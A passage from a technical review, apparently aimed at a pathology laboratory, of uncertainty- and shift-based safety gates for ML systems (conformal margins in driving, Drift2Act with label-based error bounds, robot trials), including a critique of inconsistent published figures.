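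The method's guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution of the data. If forecast errors never exceed B, then over any W consecutive steps the share of errors larger than the margin is at most α + (B + η)/(ηW). With B = 1 and η = 0.1, this limit is 11.1 per cent over 1,000 steps but 37.5 per cent over 40 steps. The guarantee therefore limits long runs of bad forecasts but still allows short ones. It covers forecast errors, not collisions, and linking the two requires the further assumption that the cautious policy eventually makes the situation easier to predict.

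The researchers trained everything at speeds between 20 and 30 m/s and then allowed the car to go faster. The table shows the average number of seconds it drove before a collision, capped at 40, and its average speed in m/s.

| Permitted speed | Fast policy only | Policy trained to use the margin | Switching by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m/s (as in training) | 33.6 s at 29.0 | 32.2 s at 29.4 | 38.7 s at 24.2 |
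| 20–40 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 | 25.0 s at 32.1 | 37.8 s at 23.9 |
| 20–50 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 | 20.1 s at 34.0 | 34.9 s at 25.3 |

Under training conditions, the gate slowed the car by 17 per cent and added about five seconds of driving without a collision. When the car could go up to 40 m/s, the gate slowed it by 32 per cent and almost doubled the time before a collision. A slower car has fewer collisions anyway, so it is fairer to compare signals at equal safety. Huang and colleagues varied the switching threshold and found that, for the same average driving time, their margin allowed a higher speed than any other signal they tried, including dropout sampling, a five-network ensemble and the forecast without a margin.

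The comparison with the ensemble is weaker than it looks because the researchers trained each of its five members on a separate fifth of the data, whereas every member of a deep ensemble trains on the full training set. Each member therefore had far fewer examples than the single network it was compared with. The result still suggests that recent errors are a good signal where they are available, and the margin needs almost no extra computation.

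The laboratory can't use this method for most of its clearances, because it may take months to learn whether a cleared slide contained a tumour. It could update a margin from the random sample that pathologists read, but with 20 readings a week the margin would change very slowly.

The middle column of the table gives results for a learned rule instead of a hand-set one. The policy received the forecast and the margin as additional inputs and could learn how to respond to them. It had more collisions than the simple threshold at every speed. Three versions with penalties for large margins did no better overall. Huang and colleagues suspect that the margin was always small during training, so the policies never learned what to do when it was large. A gate that learned only from the laboratory's ordinary weeks, when the shift alarm is almost always off, would have the same problem.

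### Shift signals with a label-based bound

Of the six systems, the one by Lamaakal and colleagues comes closest to a gate that combines an MMD test with a measure of uncertainty. Drift2Act, as they call it, watches an image classifier and also chooses how to repair it after a shift. It gathers several pieces of evidence:

- the squared MMD between the internal features of the latest 256 inputs and those of 2,048 reference inputs;
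- the change in the average entropy of the classifier's predictions;
- the change in the calibration error, the gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy on labelled cases.

The full version adds a small classifier trained to distinguish recent inputs from reference inputs, and it computes an MMD for each subgroup of the data. All the entropy values come from a single network, so the system doesn't measure disagreement.

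The system uses this evidence to update the probabilities that there is no shift, a covariate shift, a concept shift or a shift in one subgroup. It first adjusts these probabilities for the chance that the situation has changed since the last step. Then it multiplies each one by how likely the new evidence would be in that case, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the system starts with probabilities of 0.90 for no shift, 0.04 for a covariate shift, 0.03 for a concept shift and 0.03 for a subgroup shift. The MMD then rises sharply while entropy and calibration hardly change. If this pattern is 20 times as likely under a covariate shift as under no shift, twice as likely under a concept shift and five times as likely under a subgroup shift, the products are 0.90, 0.80, 0.06 and 0.15. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give a probability of 0.47 for no shift and 0.42 for a covariate shift.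 A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability of a covariate shift to 0.90. The system learned how to weigh such evidence by training on 200 artificial shifts per dataset, such as changes in stain colour or swapped labels.

The belief influences which repair the system chooses. A table of expected benefits favours adapting the network to the new inputs after a covariate shift and requesting labels after a concept shift. A label costs 0.05 units, handing cases to people costs 0.3, adapting the network costs 1, returning to an earlier version costs 1.5 and retraining costs 12.

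The actual gate uses labels. The system draws a random sample from a window of 1,024 inputs, requests their correct labels and uses Hoeffding's inequality, corrected for repeated checks, to compute an upper bound on the error rate. If the bound is at most 20 per cent, the classifier stays in use. If it is higher, the system hands cases to people and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier version. This is the strict rule from the section on thresholds, under which the model may act only while there is evidence that it is performing well.

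Lamaakal and colleagues replayed Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, one hospital at a time. They did the same with DomainNet, which contains photos, paintings, sketches and other pictures. Labels arrived 50 steps after each request. A violation is a step at which the error rate among the cases the system handled exceeds 20 per cent.

| Method | Camelyon17: violations | Camelyon17: cost | DomainNet: violations | DomainNet: cost |
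|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 46 | 3.2 | 63 | 4.1 |
| Abstention when confidence is low | 14 | 9.8 | 27 | 12.4 |
| Retraining at fixed intervals | 9 | 41.5 | 14 | 45.0 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 7 | 18.7 | 11 | 22.5 |
| Constant adaptation | 3 | 58.0 | 6 | 64.0 |
| Drift2Act with the bound | 0 | 24.6 | 1 | 29.8 |

By these figures, adding the bound removed the last seven violations on Camelyon17 and raised the cost by about a third. Constant adaptation was nearly as safe but cost more than twice as much. It also intervened on 82 per cent of the steps where the error was already within the limit, compared with 10 per cent for the full system.

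The abstention method was a weak baseline on Camelyon17. It deferred a case if the classifier's highest class probability was below 0.6. With two classes, the highest probability is always at least 0.5, so the method could defer only cases between 0.5 and 0.6. A higher threshold would probably have prevented more violations but deferred more cases.

In an appendix experiment, the MMD is the only monitor and the rest of the system stays in place. Violations rose from 0 to 3 on Camelyon17 and from 1 to 5 on DomainNet, and the first alarm came four or five steps later. Replacing the belief with a single shift score led to 4 and 6 violations, respectively, and requesting labels at a fixed rate led to 2 and 3. These results suggest that the MMD benefits from other signals, but with no test of entropy alone, they can't show how much entropy contributes or what an ensemble would add.

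Violations occurred while the bound was in force because the bound averages over 1,024 inputs and describes a window that ended 50 steps earlier, since newer labels have not arrived. Suppose the error rate jumps from 10 to 50 per cent. The average over the window reaches 20 per cent only after 256 new inputs, and the labels that show this arrive another 50 steps later. Even with a perfect bound, the classifier would make about 153 errors before then. Fast signals could cover this delay if they could stop the classifier on their own, but in Drift2Act they affect only the number of labels and the choice of repair.

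There are also reasons to doubt the published numbers. Lamaakal and colleagues define recovery time as the number of steps from the start of a shift until the error is within the limit. A system without violations should then have a recovery time of zero, but they report 62 steps for the full system on Camelyon17. For the method that only raises alarms, they report 210 steps, which implies at least 210 violations, not the 46 they report. The costs don't match the price list either. Adapting at every step costs one unit per step, so the total would reach the reported 58 units after 58 steps, yet this method reportedly took 74 steps to recover. The alarm-only method takes no priced action but has a cost of 3.2.

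The system requests at most 64 labels per step. Even if all 64 show correct answers, the published formula gives a bound of 31 per cent at the first step, which rises to about 45 per cent by the thousandth because the formula divides the permitted probability of failure among more and more checks. Both bounds are above the limit of 20 per cent. To stay in operation at the thousandth step, the system would need about 370 labels without an error. Unless it also counts labels from earlier steps, it would hand over every case from the beginning and could not have produced the other results.

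The order of the methods in the table is plausible because labels reveal errors that unlabelled signals miss. But the figures can't all be correct as defined, so a laboratory should not use them to estimate how many violations a bound would prevent or what it would cost.

### Trials on real robots

Two of the studies tested their gates on physical machines as well as in simulation, where sensors and brakes behave as the programmer specified. These machines can slip, hit things and lose track of their position.

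Huang and colleagues fitted a four-legged robot with a tracking camera to estimate its position. The camera software can lose track of that position when the robot walks fast, so they trained a small network on 43 walks to predict such a loss two steps ahead. Ten times a second, the gate added the error margin to this prediction. If the sum reached 0.8, the gate reduced the setting that controls walking speed by 20 per cent, and otherwise it raised the setting by 10 per cent. This fallback is gradual, so a single false alarm does little harm.

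The robot walked along a triangle, a rectangle and a hexagon three times each with speed settings close to those in training, then three times each with a much wider range. Each route ended where it began, so the error was the distance between the robot's start and end points. The full gate generally had a smaller error than a gate that used the prediction without the margin, and took slightly longer. On the triangle, the two were about equally accurate with the familiar settings, and the margin's advantage was clearer with the wider range. With so few walks, chance could account for some of these differences.

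For the hexagon, however, the full gate was faster than the one without a margin with the wider range of speeds. The network predicted many losses that did not happen, and the researchers had added a rule to ignore suspected false alarms. Under this rule, the robot speeds up if the prediction minus the margin is below 0.2 and the prediction plus the margin is above 1.1. For instance, a prediction of 0.6 with a margin of 0.55 meets both conditions. The rule can apply only when the margin is larger than 0.45, which means the forecasts have recently been very poor.

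The gate thus becomes more permissive when its forecast is least reliable. This is a reasonable way to avoid needless delay for a walking robot that may finish a few centimetres off its mark. In the laboratory, the same rule would clear slides because the networks' predictions for them differed too much to be useful.

Shithil and Liu worked with a robot arm that learns a task by trial and error, which is risky because the results of some actions are not yet known. Their tests included two simulated tasks and one real one, plugging in a USB connector. Before each movement, the learning policy proposes an action, and a safety critic estimates the risk that it will lead to a safety violation, such as too much force. The critic gives more weight to violations that would happen sooner, and it also estimates how uncertain the risk is.

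The critic is an evidential network, so it produces both the risk and its uncertainty in one computation. It expresses the risk on a scale where −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5 per cent and −1 to about 27 per cent. The uncertainty is the variance on this scale, β/(ν(α − 1)), where α and β describe the noise and ν measures the strength of the evidence. With α = 3, β = 2 and ν = 100, the variance is 0.01, so a predicted risk of 5 per cent is fairly certain. If ν is 1 instead, the variance is 1, and a true risk of 27 per cent is only two standard deviations from that prediction.

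If either the predicted risk or the variance reaches its threshold, the gate replaces the proposed action with one from a recovery policy, which moves the arm to a safer position. The learning policy regains control once its proposals are acceptable again. The recovery policy learned in advance from people who steered the arm by remote control out of situations close to failure, so it did not have to practise in those situations itself.

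Shithil and Liu report 13.4 to 57.1 per cent fewer unsafe events than with earlier recovery-based learning, which typically switches only when the predicted risk is high. They also report the highest final success rate among the methods they compared, so the interventions did not prevent the arm from learning the task. The gate for video streaming, by contrast, made performance worse under normal conditions.

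They also claim that the critic's uncertainty is better calibrated than that of dropout sampling or an ensemble. This is surprising because the evidential model did worse than the deep ensemble in the image tests by Hofman and colleagues, both at rejecting errors and at detecting unfamiliar images. The tasks are very different, though, and the robot's critic predicts a single number instead of choosing among many classes. A laboratory should not assume that the advantage carries over to tissue slides without testing it.

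The recovery policy depends on the critic, because its training rewarded actions that the critic rates as low-risk. If the critic wrongly rates a position as safe, the gate may fail to intervene there, and the recovery policy may steer the arm towards it. Shithil and Liu limit this danger by also training the policy to stay close to the human demonstrations. They do not guarantee that violations will never occur, since both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.
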